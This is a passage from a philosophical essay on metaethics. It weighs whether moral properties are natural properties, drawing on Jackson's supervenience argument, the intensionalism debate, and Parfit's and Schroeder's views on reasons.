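Physicalists, who hold that the physical facts are all the facts, face a similar difficulty about consciousness. In Frank Jackson's knowledge argument of 1982, Mary grows up in a black and white room and learns from books every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concludes that she has learned a non-physical fact.

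Many physicalists reply that she has learned an old fact under a new description. At first they compared her case with water, but most philosophers of mind now think that the comparison fails, as Yetter-Chappell and Chappell (2012) explain in *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics*. Someone who knew every microphysical truth could work out that H2O is a clear liquid that freezes at 0 °C, and so that it is water. Mary cannot work out what red looks like. It is also not enough to say that she lacked the concept of the experience. Suppose that someone shows her a red sheet of paper without naming its colour. She can now think about the experience, but she still learns something when she hears that ripe tomatoes are that colour. Physicalists therefore say that concepts of experience are isolated from physical concepts, meaning that no reasoning leads from one kind to the other even when both pick out the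 same property.

Yetter-Chappell and Chappell, who are not naturalists themselves, offer naturalists a parallel reply, the moral concept strategy. Their "Moral-Mary" knows every natural truth but has no moral concepts. They say that whether she could work out the moral truths if given those concepts depends on what we mean by a rational person. If being rational only requires being consistent and understanding one's concepts, she could not decide between consequentialism and deontology, since a well-informed person could hold either without contradiction. According to the strategy, this explains why Moore's question feels open, and that feeling does not imply that there is a separate moral property.

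The strategy also offers a reply to Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that "right" stands for whatever people with good moral judgement would call right, and that having good moral judgement is a natural property, such as thinking like a utilitarian. Then "right" stands for maximising happiness on both planets, and our deontological twins are mistaken. If a critic asks why thinking like a utilitarian counts as good judgement, the naturalist says that only moral concepts can explain it, and gives the same answer at every further step. This resembles Hambly's regress, since one normative notion leads to another without end. But his regress is vicious only if Nadia needs a new way of thinking at each stage, and on this strategy she can doubt the identity without any of the later stages. The drawback is that no naturalistic account of reference confirms the identity. We have to accept that maximising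 happiness is rightness to conclude that "right" stands for it, and deontologists can use the same strategy to conclude that "right" stands for something else.

The parallel with consciousness is only partial. Physicalists have theories of why concepts of experience are isolated. According to one, a concept of seeing red partly consists of the experience itself, which would explain why nobody can acquire it from books. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell suggest that moral concepts might be isolated because of how they guide action and because of feelings such as guilt and righteous anger, but they leave the full account to naturalists.

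A deeper difference is that better reasoning might help Moral-Mary but would not help Mary. Many philosophers think basic moral truths are a priori. If they are, someone with perfect insight, and not just consistency, could work out the moral facts from the natural ones. This helps the naturalist in one way. Dualists about the mind can argue that a world physically like ours but without consciousness is conceivable and therefore possible, whereas few people think they can conceive of a world with the same natural facts as ours but different moral facts. Even non-naturalists usually say there could be no such world.

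But if perfect insight would reveal that what one ought to do is what maximises happiness, the identity is a priori. Hambly's argument applies only to a posteriori identities, so a naturalist who accepted this would escape it without having to say that the identity is true by meaning. She would then have to explain what this insight is, since it comes neither from observation nor from understanding the words. Hambly knows of no naturalist who explicitly takes this position, probably because naturalists tend to distrust knowledge of that kind.

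## “Triangular” and “trilateral”: whether necessary equivalence makes two properties one

Suppose someone knew that, in every possible world, people ought to do exactly what maximises happiness. She could still ask whether being what one ought to do and maximising happiness are one property or two that necessarily occur together. Geometry has a simpler case. Every side of a closed, straight-sided figure has two ends, and two ends meet at every corner, so the figure has as many angles as sides. Necessarily, then, a figure is triangular (has three angles) if and only if it is trilateral (has three sides). Anyone can work this out, but the equivalence does not seem to be true by meaning, because someone can count a figure's corners without thinking about its sides.

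Elliott Sober argued in 1982 that triangularity and trilaterality are two properties. In a case like his, a machine traces the edge of a metal plate, counts the sides and rings a bell if there are three. The bell seems to ring because the plate has three sides, not because it has three angles. An opponent can accept that sides are not angles and that the machine responds to sides, but reply that "three-sided" and "three-angled" still describe the same property of the whole plate.

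This reply relies on intensionalism, the view that properties are identical if and only if they are necessarily coextensive, meaning the same things have them in every possible world. Intensionalists can still distinguish having a heart from having a kidney, since an animal could have had one without the other. Hyperintensionalists disagree, because they think two properties can differ even if nothing could have one without the other. The dispute matters to ethics because intensionalism seems to give naturalists an argument that doesn't require them to define any moral word.

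### From supervenience to identity

If Ben does wrong by beating his dog, so does anyone whose act matches his in every non-moral respect, including motives, effects, history and surroundings. This follows from supervenience, the thesis that two acts can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. According to Skarsaune's *How To Be a Moral Platonist*, every prominent non-naturalist realist accepts that value supervenes on descriptive properties.

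Frank Jackson argued in 1998, building on work by Jaegwon Kim, that anyone who accepts this should be a naturalist. To see how the argument works, pretend that only three wrong acts are possible:

- Ann breaks a promise to visit a sick friend because she would rather watch television.
- Ben beats his dog because he enjoys it.
- Cora steals coins from a blind man's cup.

Let A be a complete description of the natural features of Ann's act, including, for example, the fact that no emergency kept her at home. Let B and C be complete descriptions of the other two acts, and let N be the property of fitting A or B or C. Every wrong act has N, since there are only these three. Could an act have N without being wrong? It would have to fit one of the descriptions, say B. It would then be exactly like Ben's act in every natural way and yet not be wrong, which supervenience rules out. So being wrong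 and having N are necessarily coextensive. Without the pretence the list would be infinitely long, but the reasoning would be the same:

1. Two possible acts that are alike in every natural way must be alike in whether they are wrong.
2. If some properties are natural, so is the property of having all of them, and so is the property of having at least one of them, however many there are.
3. So there is a natural property N that all and only wrong acts have, in every possible world (from 1 and 2).
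4. Necessarily coextensive properties are identical.
5. So wrongness is N, a natural property.

Moore's question has no force against this argument, which does not claim that "wrong" means anything like "fits A or B or C".

Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, gave a version that compares whole worlds. If two worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically, so any ethical claim is equivalent to some claim in purely descriptive words. They described this as a very strong case that ethical properties are descriptive, but not a proof. Williamson objected in 2001 that Jackson's supervenience claim is too weak to show that ethical and descriptive properties are coextensive, and that the stronger claims that would show it are more dubious. A claim that only compares whole worlds allows a perfectly symmetrical world in which two people tell exactly similar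 lies, one wrongly and the other not, though no description fits one lie and not the other. Premise 1 rules this out because it compares acts, and few people will find it dubious on that account. *A New and Improved Supervenience Argument for Ethical Descriptivism* raises a different worry, that Jackson's argument starts and ends with metaphysics but goes through language in between. The numbered version avoids this too, since it needs a property for each wrong act but not a sentence that lists them all.

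### A property made from a list

N is a strange property, and no scientist would have a use for it. Ann's, Ben's and Cora's acts seem to have little in common apart from being on the list, and nobody could compile the list without already knowing which acts are wrong.

On the other hand, everything on the list is natural. Bader, in *The grounding argument against non-reductive moral realism*, finds it hard to see how joining natural properties with "and" and "or" could produce a property of another kind. Leary agrees that this is intuitive, but points out that the intuition relies on a prior idea of what makes properties the same in kind, which the two sides have failed to explain. Still, a naturalist doesn't need N to be scientifically interesting. If wrongness were N, an act's being wrong would be nothing more than its having certain natural features, and Moore would have been mistaken.

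The lack of anything in common is a more serious problem. Sinclair (2024), in *Metaethics and the Nature of Properties*, invents the word "BAS" for anything that is David Bowie, the last meal of the philosopher Averroes or the number seven. There may be a property of being BAS, but the three things are not really alike. Realists think wrong acts are alike, since each of them is not to be done. Jackson answers that the acts on the list must share a descriptive pattern, because people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. A non-naturalist can reply that they learn to recognise wrongness itself.

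Streumer (2011), in *Are normative properties descriptive properties?*, argues that if normative properties were descriptive, it would be possible to say which descriptive properties they are, and it isn't. He also accepts another of Jackson's arguments, that no normative property is irreducibly normative, and concludes that there are no normative properties. One-term naturalists would reject the demand to say which property wrongness is. But someone who identifies wrongness with N because of the direct argument has to admit that she doesn't know what N is, except that it belongs to all and only the wrong acts.

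### Could the same act have been right?

According to premise 1, any act naturally just like Ben's is wrong in every possible world. A non-naturalist can accept a weaker claim, that moral laws may connect natural features with wrongness, so that an act naturally just like Ben's has to be wrong only as long as those laws hold. In the same way, the laws of nature guarantee that a pane of glass with exactly the same structure as a fragile pane is also fragile, but under different laws it might not have been. In 2002 Kit Fine proposed that moral truths have their own kind of necessity, normative necessity, which does not reduce to metaphysical necessity, the kind that covers every possible world.

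Gideon Rosen developed the proposal in 2017 and 2020. According to *Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* (Vogelmann 2023), Rosen holds that non-naturalism is incompatible with strict supervenience, not merely unable to explain it. Fine and Rosen think that strict necessities follow from the natures of things. The nature of pain doesn't include the wrongness of causing it, and on a non-naturalist view the nature of wrongness doesn't include anything about pain. So nothing rules out a remote world in which people cause the same pain under different moral laws. Moral principles could still be necessary in the weaker sense that they would have held however the natural facts had turned out.

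If that is right, the direct argument fails, because wrongness and N coincide only in worlds with our moral laws, and a property must coincide with itself in every world.

The usual complaint is that some worlds would then contain a genocide naturally identical to the one in Rwanda but morally wonderful. Bader answers on behalf of the weaker view that if moral laws might have been different, it doesn't follow that they might have been anything at all. Perhaps every possible system of moral laws must meet conditions, such as treating like cases alike, that rule out such a world. But Bader also has a better objection to the view, which is that if several systems are possible, it's hard to see how anyone could find out which one holds in our world. Observation wouldn't help, because the natural facts could be the same under each system, and reasoning could at most show which systems are possible.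 So a non-naturalist who thinks people know some basic moral principles has good reason to say that those principles hold in all possible worlds.

Most non-naturalists do say this and, like Moore, deny that the principles are true by meaning. In 2021 Paul Boghossian defended a version of this view, arguing that moral principles are synthetic but that people can be justified in believing them a priori. He thinks a modified version of Moore's argument shows that nobody can analyse moral judgements in non-moral terms, and that people can understand a moral principle without accepting it. He grants that the argument doesn't settle whether understanding a principle could be enough to justify believing it, and he argues separately that it could not. If Boghossian is right, we can know without observation that torturing people for fun is wrong, but not just by understanding "torture" and "wrong".

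So a hedonist and a follower of Moore could agree that, in every possible world, an act is wrong if and only if it causes needless pain, and that this is not true by definition. They would still disagree about whether wrongness is a natural property, unless premise 4 settles the matter.

### Even primes and square roots of four

Premise 4 is intensionalism, and the main argument against it is a collection of examples. Moberger (2019) discusses several in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*. Derek Parfit's example is the number two, which is the only even prime and the positive square root of four. Any number with one property must have the other, but the first concerns how two relates to the other primes and the second concerns how it relates to four. Jonas Olson's example pairs being a round square with being an even prime larger than two. Nothing could have either property, so they have the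 same instances in every possible world, and intensionalism implies that they are the same property.

Moberger warns that some examples in the literature beg the question. Russ Shafer-Landau suggested that identity and necessary coextension are two relations, although intensionalism implies that they are one. But they always hold together only if intensionalism is true, so anyone who accepts that they do has already accepted intensionalism.

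Streumer thinks that people who find such examples convincing are confusing properties with concepts. He also asks where the multiplication of properties would stop. If "has three sides" and "has three angles" stand for different properties, perhaps "has six half-sides and six half-angles" stands for another. Moberger replies that the charge of confusion needs independent support. Critics who say that moral opinions are only feelings projected onto the world can offer an evolutionary account of why people would project them, but Streumer offers nothing comparable.

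Williamson has since offered some support of this kind in *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (Fine and Williamson 2026). His example uses "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, but "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false. Yet the words are synonyms, so the two sentences should have the same meaning. Williamson suggests that people judge a "because" sentence by whether it would helpfully answer a "why" question, and so mistake a difference between words for a difference in the world.

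This shows that our sense of a difference can mislead us. It doesn't show that it always does. Apart from the words, nothing distinguishes furze from gorse, whereas the sides of a plate really are different from its angles. Fine replies to Williamson that a sentence may be connected with several facts in the world, and not just one. "Johnny is having ice cream" and "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, but only the second mentions the chocolate as one of the ways in which it could be true. That is why a child who may have ice cream cannot infer that he may have both. On Fine's account, then, language can make distinctions between necessarily equivalent sentences without projecting anything onto the world, even if the facts themselves are as coarse as intensionalists think. (Fine doesn't believe that they are.)

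A hyperintensionalist also has to say how finely properties divide. Moberger explores the proposal that properties are identical only if nobody can distinguish them conceptually. On this proposal, being water and being H2O are two properties, though the same stuff always has both. Moore could then safely infer a difference in property from a difference in meaning, but naturalists never denied that there are two concepts. If every conceptual difference brings a difference in property, learning that wrongness differs from every natural property is no more informative than learning that "salt" differs in meaning from "sodium chloride". Bader rightly asks for a criterion that tracks differences in the world. Being round and red, for example, should be the same property as being red and round.

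### Whether a general theory of properties may decide the matter

It can seem odd that a question about wrongness should depend on whether three-sidedness is the same property as three-angledness. Suikkanen (2024), in *Metaethics and the Nature of Properties*, the paper to which Sinclair was replying, assumes that the dispute between naturalists and non-naturalists should depend only on what is distinctive of normative properties, so he looks for a theory of properties that leaves both positions open. Some nominalists say that a property is just a set of actual and possible things, so that wrongness is the set of all possible wrong acts. Sets with the same members are identical, so this theory directly implies Jackson's conclusion. Other philosophers say that a property is a universal, a single entity that many things can share. Suikkanen argues that non-naturalists cannot explain why wrongness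 always occurs in acts with the right natural features if universals are located in the things that have them, and that naturalists face difficulties if universals exist outside space and time. He concludes that only trope theory is neutral. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the blueness of one mug, and on this theory blueness in general is a set of tropes that resemble one another.

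Sinclair doubts that trope theory is neutral. Trope theorists typically introduce tropes to explain causation, as when the heat of this fire boils the water, but many non-naturalists think that wrongness causes nothing. Sinclair also notes that nominalists need not be intensionalists. David Lewis, for example, allowed properties to be sets with an internal structure, and two such sets can differ even when the same things have both properties.

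Suikkanen's assumption is doubtful too. General theories often settle particular disputes. The conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, and physicists can rely on it without examining what is distinctive of each design. If there were an overwhelming case for intensionalism, non-naturalists could not reject it just because it conflicts with their view. But the case is not overwhelming, and Sinclair adds that Jackson's conclusion is compatible with much of non-naturalism. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still say that moral words have a meaning of their own, that nobody learns from experience which acts they apply to, and that they have no place in causal laws.

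### One property without naturalism

Williamson goes further in *Good as Usual* (2025), where he combines intensionalism with moral realism and holds that intensionalism favours neither naturalism nor non-naturalism. He gives his reasoning in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021). He argues that logic, semantics and mathematics already use a simple and powerful theory on which each predicate stands for a property and necessarily coextensive predicates stand for the same one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for moral words. If torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, then wrongly torturing children for fun and torturing children for fun are one property, though only the first description uses a moral word. The state of affairs of torture for fun being wrong is also the same as the state of affairs of seven being prime, because both hold in every possible world, a result Williamson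 calls "strange, but true".

Williamson denies that such identities reduce the moral to the natural. If "wrong" and some long natural description stand for the same property, this no more shows that the property is natural than that it is moral. He thinks normative words differ from other words, but that properties do not divide in the same way. Premises 1 to 4 would then establish that wrongness is N, but calling N natural would only describe one of its names. A theologian could reason in the same way that if a loving God exists in every possible world and forbids exactly the wrong acts, being forbidden by God is also the same property as N. Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson that this kind of realism is easy to establish, but objects that it leaves people without an answer to what to do (Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*).

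Bader suggests how an identity could still count as a reduction. Although identity is symmetric, the naturalist claims only that every normative property is identical to a descriptive one, not that every descriptive property is identical to a normative one. This answers Williamson only if we restrict which expressions count as normative. "Red, and either wrong or not wrong" contains a moral word and applies in every possible world to exactly the red things. If it counts as normative, the property of being red has a normative name too.

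### Keeping the necessity without the identity

Non-naturalists who reject intensionalism still have to explain why wrongness and N are necessarily equivalent. As Väyrynen (2016) observes, supervenience is a necessary connection and so needs an explanation, and a theory without a good one is worse for it. Naturalists can explain the equivalence easily, since they hold that wrongness and N are the same property.

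Bader and Leary both appeal to grounding, the relation we have in mind when we say that one thing holds in virtue of another. Ben's act is wrong in virtue of the pain it causes and his reason for causing it. Bader first considers using grounds to distinguish necessarily coextensive properties. On his account a plate is triangular in virtue of its angles and trilateral in virtue of its sides, so these are two properties. (Moberger objects that being triangular just is having three angles, and nothing can hold in virtue of itself.)

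But Bader shows that this criterion brings the direct argument back in a new form. Ann's act is wrong in virtue of the natural features in description A, and it has N in virtue of the same features, since it has N by fitting A. The same is true of Ben's act and Cora's. So wrongness and N have exactly the same grounds, and by the new criterion they are identical. A non-naturalist might answer that wrongness has a further ground, the moral law that connects such features with wrongness. Bader thinks this mistakes a law that governs the grounding for one of the grounds. Similarly, when a stone breaks a window, the laws of nature govern the causing but are not among the causes, and a rule of logic takes us from premises to a conclusion without being one of the premises.

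His own solution is that the features in A give rise to N and to wrongness through two different relations. Logic guarantees that an act that fits A also fits A or B or C, but the act is wrong because of a moral law. Two properties can therefore share all their grounds and still be distinct. The solution is coherent, but it requires the non-naturalist to accept a special moral kind of grounding that does not reduce to any other. A naturalist who found non-natural wrongness mysterious will hardly find this kind of grounding less mysterious.

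Leary tries to explain the connection through essences, where a thing's essence is what it is to be that thing. She thinks non-naturalism is best understood as a claim about the essences of normative properties, and that it is compatible with natural facts fully grounding every particular normative fact. As Suikkanen describes her proposal, some properties are hybrids, whose essences link them to both natural and purely normative properties. Cruelty might be an example, if it is part of what cruelty is both that hurting an animal for pleasure is cruel and that cruel acts are wrong. Ben's act would then have to be wrong because of what cruelty is, though the essence of wrongness itself includes no natural feature. Critics reply that this only replaces one mystery with another, since we now need to know why one property should have an essence that joins two such different things. The objection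 has some force, but any explanation of this kind stops somewhere, and the essence of cruelty is not an obviously bad place to stop.

### What it is to be wrong

If necessary equivalence is not enough for naturalism, we need to know what would be. Fine's much-discussed 1994 example is Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither could exist without the other, but the set seems to depend on Socrates and not the reverse. Being that set consists in having Socrates as a member, whereas someone could know everything about what Socrates is without having heard of sets. A real definition states what it is to be a certain thing, as opposed to what a word means. To be a vixen is to be a female fox, and to be water is to be H2O, but only the first also gives the meaning of a word.

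A real definition explains one thing in terms of another, and not the reverse. We explain what water is in terms of hydrogen and oxygen, but we don't explain what hydrogen and oxygen are in terms of water. So a naturalist who offers a real definition of a moral property claims more than that it and some natural property always occur together. She claims, for example, that to be wrong is to cause needless suffering, and that causing needless suffering is what wrongness consists in.

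This claim is easy to confuse with a claim about what makes acts wrong. Rosen (2010) notes that philosophers have distinguished the two at least since Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross. Ross thought that breaking a promise tends to make an act wrong, but not that being wrong consists in breaking a promise or anything similar. A non-naturalist can agree that, in all possible worlds, causing needless suffering is what makes every wrong act wrong. Most arguments for moral principles therefore don't settle the disagreement between naturalists and non-naturalists. If we consider a hundred cases and find that the acts we judge wrong are always those that cause needless suffering, we have evidence for both views.

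N is a poor real definition. Ann's act is wrong because of its own features, and it is hard to believe that the dogs and blind men elsewhere in the list have anything to do with what it is for her to wrong her friend. In Jackson's defence, he offered the list only to show that wrongness is descriptive, and relied on mature folk morality to identify which property it is. But a definition by role has the same problem if it picks out a property without explaining why having that property is all there is to being wrong.

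Williamson would say that the search for a one-way definition repeats the mistake about furze. On his view, if "wrong" and "causes needless suffering" stand for one property, there is one answer to what that property is, and one phrase seems to explain the other only because of how helpful each phrase is to us. But he allows that some terms may be more "joint-carving", meaning that they match the real divisions in the world more closely. A naturalist who accepts his intensionalism could therefore claim that "causes needless suffering" marks such a division and that "wrong" does so only by standing for the same property. She would need an argument for this beyond necessary equivalence, just as the hyperintensionalist naturalist does for her definition.

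The property of causing needless suffering would have to explain both which acts are wrong and why anyone has a reason not to do them, just as water's composition explains how water behaves.

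## “A reason is what promotes a desire”: the objections from normativity and triviality

A naturalist who says what wrongness is also has to explain why anyone has a reason not to do what is wrong. In *Realism and Reduction*, Mark Schroeder (2005) suggests that naturalists explain all other normative notions in terms of reasons, and then say in non-normative words what a reason is. A wrong act, for example, might be one that people have especially strong reasons not to do. Many non-naturalists would accept all but the last step. Joseph Raz and Jean Hampton, neither of whom favoured naturalism, thought that whatever is normative is so because of its connection with reasons.

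Schroeder took the last step in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). Suppose there will be dancing at a party tonight, and Ronnie loves dancing but Bradley hates it. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley, and the difference seems to lie in what the two men want. Schroeder generalises from cases like this to the view that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if it helps to explain why doing it would promote something she desires.

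Hambly cites Schroeder's account as an actual example of a naturalist identity, since Schroeder holds that being a reason is the same property as being a fact of this kind. Schroeder doesn't claim that the equivalence is true by meaning, and someone who denies that reasons depend on desires may still understand the word "reason". But if the equivalence states what it is to be a reason, it holds in every possible world.

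As a reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, Schroeder separates a reason from the conditions that make it one. Ronnie's reason to go is that there will be dancing. His love of dancing explains why this is a reason for him, but it is not part of the reason. So Ronnie can decide whether to go by thinking about the party rather than himself, as people usually do.

The theory may seem to give people too many reasons. If you want more iron in your diet, you apparently have a reason to eat your car, because it contains iron. Schroeder replies that when a speaker says only that there is a reason to do something, hearers assume the speaker has a fairly good one in mind. The claim about the car sounds crazy at first, less crazy when the speaker mentions the iron, and less again when the speaker adds that this is about as poor as a reason could be. Schroeder admits that some of the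 oddness remains.

The view may also seem to give people too few reasons. Parfit imagines someone who does not care whether she will be in agony next year. He thinks she still has a reason to avoid it. Schroeder argues that some facts are reasons for everyone, because they help to explain how to promote any desire. Agony, for instance, would get in the way of almost anything she might want to do. But this seems to be the wrong explanation. She surely has a reason to avoid agony because of what it is like, not because it would interfere with her other projects.

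This is a serious objection to Schroeder's theory, but a naturalist who doesn't think reasons depend on desires could make it too. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit also tried to rule out every identity of this sort, including one that gave the right answer in all cases. He meant these objections to work even against naturalists who carefully distinguish concepts from properties.

### Could anyone learn anything from it?

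Parfit begins his triviality objection by supposing that Schroeder's identity is true. Then whenever a fact helps to explain how an act would promote a desire, it is a reason for that act. But if being such a fact and being a reason are the same property, this seems to mean only that whenever a fact has that property, it has it. Everyone already accepts that, including people who think that reasons have nothing to do with desires. Yet the theory is not trivial, since philosophers have disagreed about it for centuries. Parfit concludes that it cannot be an identity.

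Naturalists answer that heat is molecular motion, and that physicists learned a great deal by discovering this. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, argues that the comparison fails. "Hot" means, roughly, having whatever property has certain effects, such as melting ice, and scientists discovered that this property is molecular motion. But the property that has the effects is not the same as the property of having them. The Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine. So the discovery about heat was informative because it connected two different properties.

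According to Parfit, the concept of a reason contains no such gap. To be a reason is to count in favour of an act, not to have whatever property makes a fact count in favour of it. He makes this point against Julia Markovits, whose view is close to Schroeder's but appeals to the desires people would have after informed deliberation. Markovits may say that when a fact shows how an act would fulfil a desire, this *makes* the fact count in favour of the act. That claim would be informative, but it relates two different properties, and a non-naturalist could accept it.

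Parfit is right about heat, but not every informative identity works this way. What makes a plate circular is also what being circular consists in. "Circular" does not mean "having whatever property makes a thing roll", yet a child can learn something from the definition of a circle. Parfit could reply that this definition is true by meaning and only spells out a concept the child already had. He would then need to show that identities that aren't true by meaning can be informative only by connecting two properties.

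In Kirchin's collection *Reading Parfit* (2017), J. L. Dowell and David Sobel reconstruct Parfit's triviality objection as a dilemma. They take Parfit to think that Schroeder's identity is informative only if the word "reason" picks out the property of being a reason by some further property of it, as "water" picks out a liquid by its falling as rain. If this further property is normative, the naturalist has to identify it with a natural property too, and the problem returns, much as it does in Hambly's regress. If it is natural, the identity gives us no normative information, and the naturalist has not said anything about reasons that her opponents deny.

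Dowell and Sobel think Parfit follows Frege in assuming that whatever people learn from an identity statement must be part of what its words mean. If Kripke is right about names, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" means the same as "Hesperus is Hesperus", although people can learn something only from the first. So naturalists and non-naturalists both need another account of how people learn from such sentences.

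One example comes from Robert Stalnaker. Some chemists have a sample of water and do not yet know whether it is H2O or XYZ. Ella tests it and tells the others, "Water is H2O." What she says is true in every possible world, so it doesn't rule any of them out. But her colleagues know that if the sample had been XYZ, her sentence would have been false. So when they accept her sentence as true, they rule out that the sample is XYZ. They were thinking of water as the stuff in the sample, which is not part of what "water" means.

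A naturalist can say something similar about reasons. The description people use to think of reasons can be entirely natural without "reason" losing its normative meaning, since the description is not the word's meaning. This answers the objection as Parfit stated it, but doesn't explain how people recognise reasons, which was Hambly's question and remains hard.

David Copp replies more directly. He distinguishes worldly facts, which are states of affairs such as there being water in a lake, from propositional facts, which are true propositions. The proposition that water is H2O is not the proposition that water is water, because people can believe one and doubt the other. Suppose, as a utilitarian might hold, that being wrong is undermining the general welfare. Then a single state of affairs makes it true both that torture is wrong and that torture undermines the general welfare, but these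 are still two propositions. So when someone who has both concepts learns of the identity, she comes to believe a proposition she did not believe before.

Copp also uses this distinction to answer Parfit's charge that naturalism is "close to nihilism". Parfit had argued that if non-normative words can state every fact, we do not need normative ones. Copp replies that people who had only the concept of undermining the general welfare could not believe that torture is wrong, adopt a policy of avoiding wrongdoing, or understand someone who denied that wrongness has anything to do with welfare.

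The triviality objection therefore depends on something very like the second of Moore's bridging premises, that expressions with different meanings stand for different properties. Parfit infers that there are two properties from the fact that we can learn something from an identity claim. Copp offers an explanation of how we can learn something from such a claim without there being two properties, as do Dowell and Sobel.

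### Heat and cabbages

Parfit also thinks naturalism is false because natural facts and facts about what matters belong to different categories. Heat might have turned out to be various things, but given what "heat" means, it could not have turned out to be a cabbage. Similarly, anyone who understands what it is for a fact to count in favour of an act is supposed to see that this could not be a natural property. According to *The World is Not Enough* (2019), Parfit suggested this well before he named it the Normativity Objection, and it provoked little response until *On What Matters*.

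Most of the responses have been unfavourable. *What Normativity Cannot Be* grants that rivers could not be sonnets and that justice could not be the number four. But these examples show only that our concepts rule out some identities, and give no reason to think that justice could not be a natural property that all and only just things have. Copp similarly objects that even if the concept of wrongness rules out that wrongness is a horse, it doesn't follow that the concept rules out everything natural.

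Naturalists who compare moral words with "water" hold that competent speakers may know very little about what a word stands for. Parfit's examples do raise the question of how, on this view, speakers can know without investigation that justice is not a number. Speakers probably know what sort of thing the word is for. Anyone who understands "water" knows that it names a kind of stuff, and anyone who understands "just" knows that it applies to people, laws and actions because of what they are like. That is enough to exclude numbers and cabbages, but not natural properties of people, laws and actions.

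Parfit's premise here is narrower than Moore's. He need only hold that a difference in meaning brings a difference in property when one of the concepts is normative, and the example of salt and sodium chloride does not refute this. But his evidence for it is what a person notices when she reflects on the concept of a reason. Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, connects the normativity objection with Moore's appeal to introspection. The premise is therefore only as reliable as our ability to tell by reflection what a concept stands for, and Moore was wrong about "ought" when he relied on that ability.

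Part of the objection's appeal may come from a misunderstanding of what naturalists claim. Schroeder quotes a textbook in which Alexander Miller describes synthetic naturalists as holding that moral properties are identical to non-moral ones, which is a contradiction. Schroeder compares reasons and goodness with shapes. Neither a point nor a distance is a two-dimensional shape, but points and a distance combined in the right way make a circle, which is. Similarly, if being good is contributing to overall happiness, the ingredients (contributing, overall, happiness) are not normative, and the surprising part of the theory is that they make up a normative property.

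A non-naturalist will want to know what makes that property normative. According to Schroeder, naturalists can agree with Raz and Hampton that a property is normative if we have to analyse it partly in terms of reasons. They disagree only about whether there is anything more to say about reasons. But Copp thinks that accounts of this kind do not explain what normativity consists in. There are reasons of etiquette for putting the fork on the left, and these do not seem normative in the way that moral reasons are, so we still need to know what makes a reason normative. On Copp's own theory, normative truths depend on which rules would best help people to cope with certain problems that all human beings face, such as the difficulty of living together without constant conflict. An act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks the moral code that would do most to solve that problem. Whether or not this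 is right, naturalists need an account of this kind if they want to say that a natural property is also a normative one.

### “Just too different”

Many philosophers reject naturalism without relying on any of these arguments, because they find it incredible. David Enoch wrote in 2011 that normative properties are "just too different" from natural ones, and Thomas Nagel had said earlier that if there are objective values, "they have to be objective values, not objective anything else."

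Schroeder explains this reaction with an example from a comic strip, in which a student argues that only God can be holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists believe that the strong nuclear force does this. Suppose a physicist announces that she believes in God, because God is the strong nuclear force. We would reply that she is an atheist, since the strong nuclear force didn't create the universe and doesn't know or love anyone. She might answer that "God created the universe" means that God is present in creative people, but then she is using "created" in a strange sense. If she insists that the word always has this sense, she will also be wrong about what carpenters do.

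Schroeder thinks that non-naturalists expect the same thing to happen with reasons. He grants that a reduction would change the subject if it made enough of our central beliefs about reasons false. But he thinks the prospects are better here, because most of our central beliefs about normative matters connect one normative notion with another. For example, many philosophers say that people who judge that they ought to do something are motivated to do it, but nearly all of them add "if they are rational". A naturalist can then choose an account of rationality that fits this claim, without having to say anything strange about carpenters. Schroeder admits that there are exceptions. Torturing children for pleasure is obviously wrong, and no naturalist may deny it. We can only find out whether a particular reduction respects such beliefs by working through it in detail.

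This is a good explanation of why someone might doubt that a reduction will succeed, but a weaker one of why the idea of a reduction seems absurd, since people have that reaction before they have looked at any details. Enoch replies that non-naturalists can explain the reaction more simply, by saying that normative properties seem different from natural ones because they are different.

Naturalists have explanations that compete with his. Golub observes in *Normative reference as a normative question* that they can accept that normative concepts guide action in a distinctive way and say that this is what we notice. Copp develops this idea with an analogy. Someone who adores cats may think of them as lovable in themselves, and may object that no cat could be a mere animal because no mere animal is lovable in itself. She has mistaken a feature of how she thinks about cats for a feature of cats.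 Similarly, a person with a policy of avoiding wrongdoing thinks of wrong acts as things to be avoided. Wrongness then seems to repel her by itself, which she thinks no natural property could do.

Copp's explanation can't be complete. People also think of spiders and toothache in ways that involve strong motives, yet hardly anyone concludes that they aren't natural. His explanation also implies that people who don't care about morality should find naturalism easier to believe, and nobody has shown that they do. N. G. Laskowski proposed a related explanation in 2019. He thinks the difficulty of believing reductions is psychological, and suggests that normative concepts are hybrids that partly represent a property and partly involve an attitude like desire. A reduction gives us an account of the property but nothing that corresponds to the attitude, so we feel that something is missing. This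 explanation applies less obviously to toothache than Copp's does, because the concept of toothache doesn't require such an attitude.

If either explanation is roughly right, people would have the feeling whether or not naturalism is true, so the feeling would be weak evidence against it. Enoch's explanation is simpler only if we ignore the whole class of properties it adds, which nobody needs for any other purpose, though non-naturalists think they have other grounds for believing in them.

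### Changing the meaning on purpose

Some naturalists have accepted that defining a moral word in natural terms will leave out some of its old meaning. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that ordinary words such as "good" are too vague to be worth analysing, and that philosophers should replace them with clearer ones. He proposed a reforming definition, on which a good thing is one that a person would desire after repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his aversion in this way.

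Peter Railton proposed something similar in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want himself, as he is now, to want clear fluids instead, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. Railton treats morally right acts as those that would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

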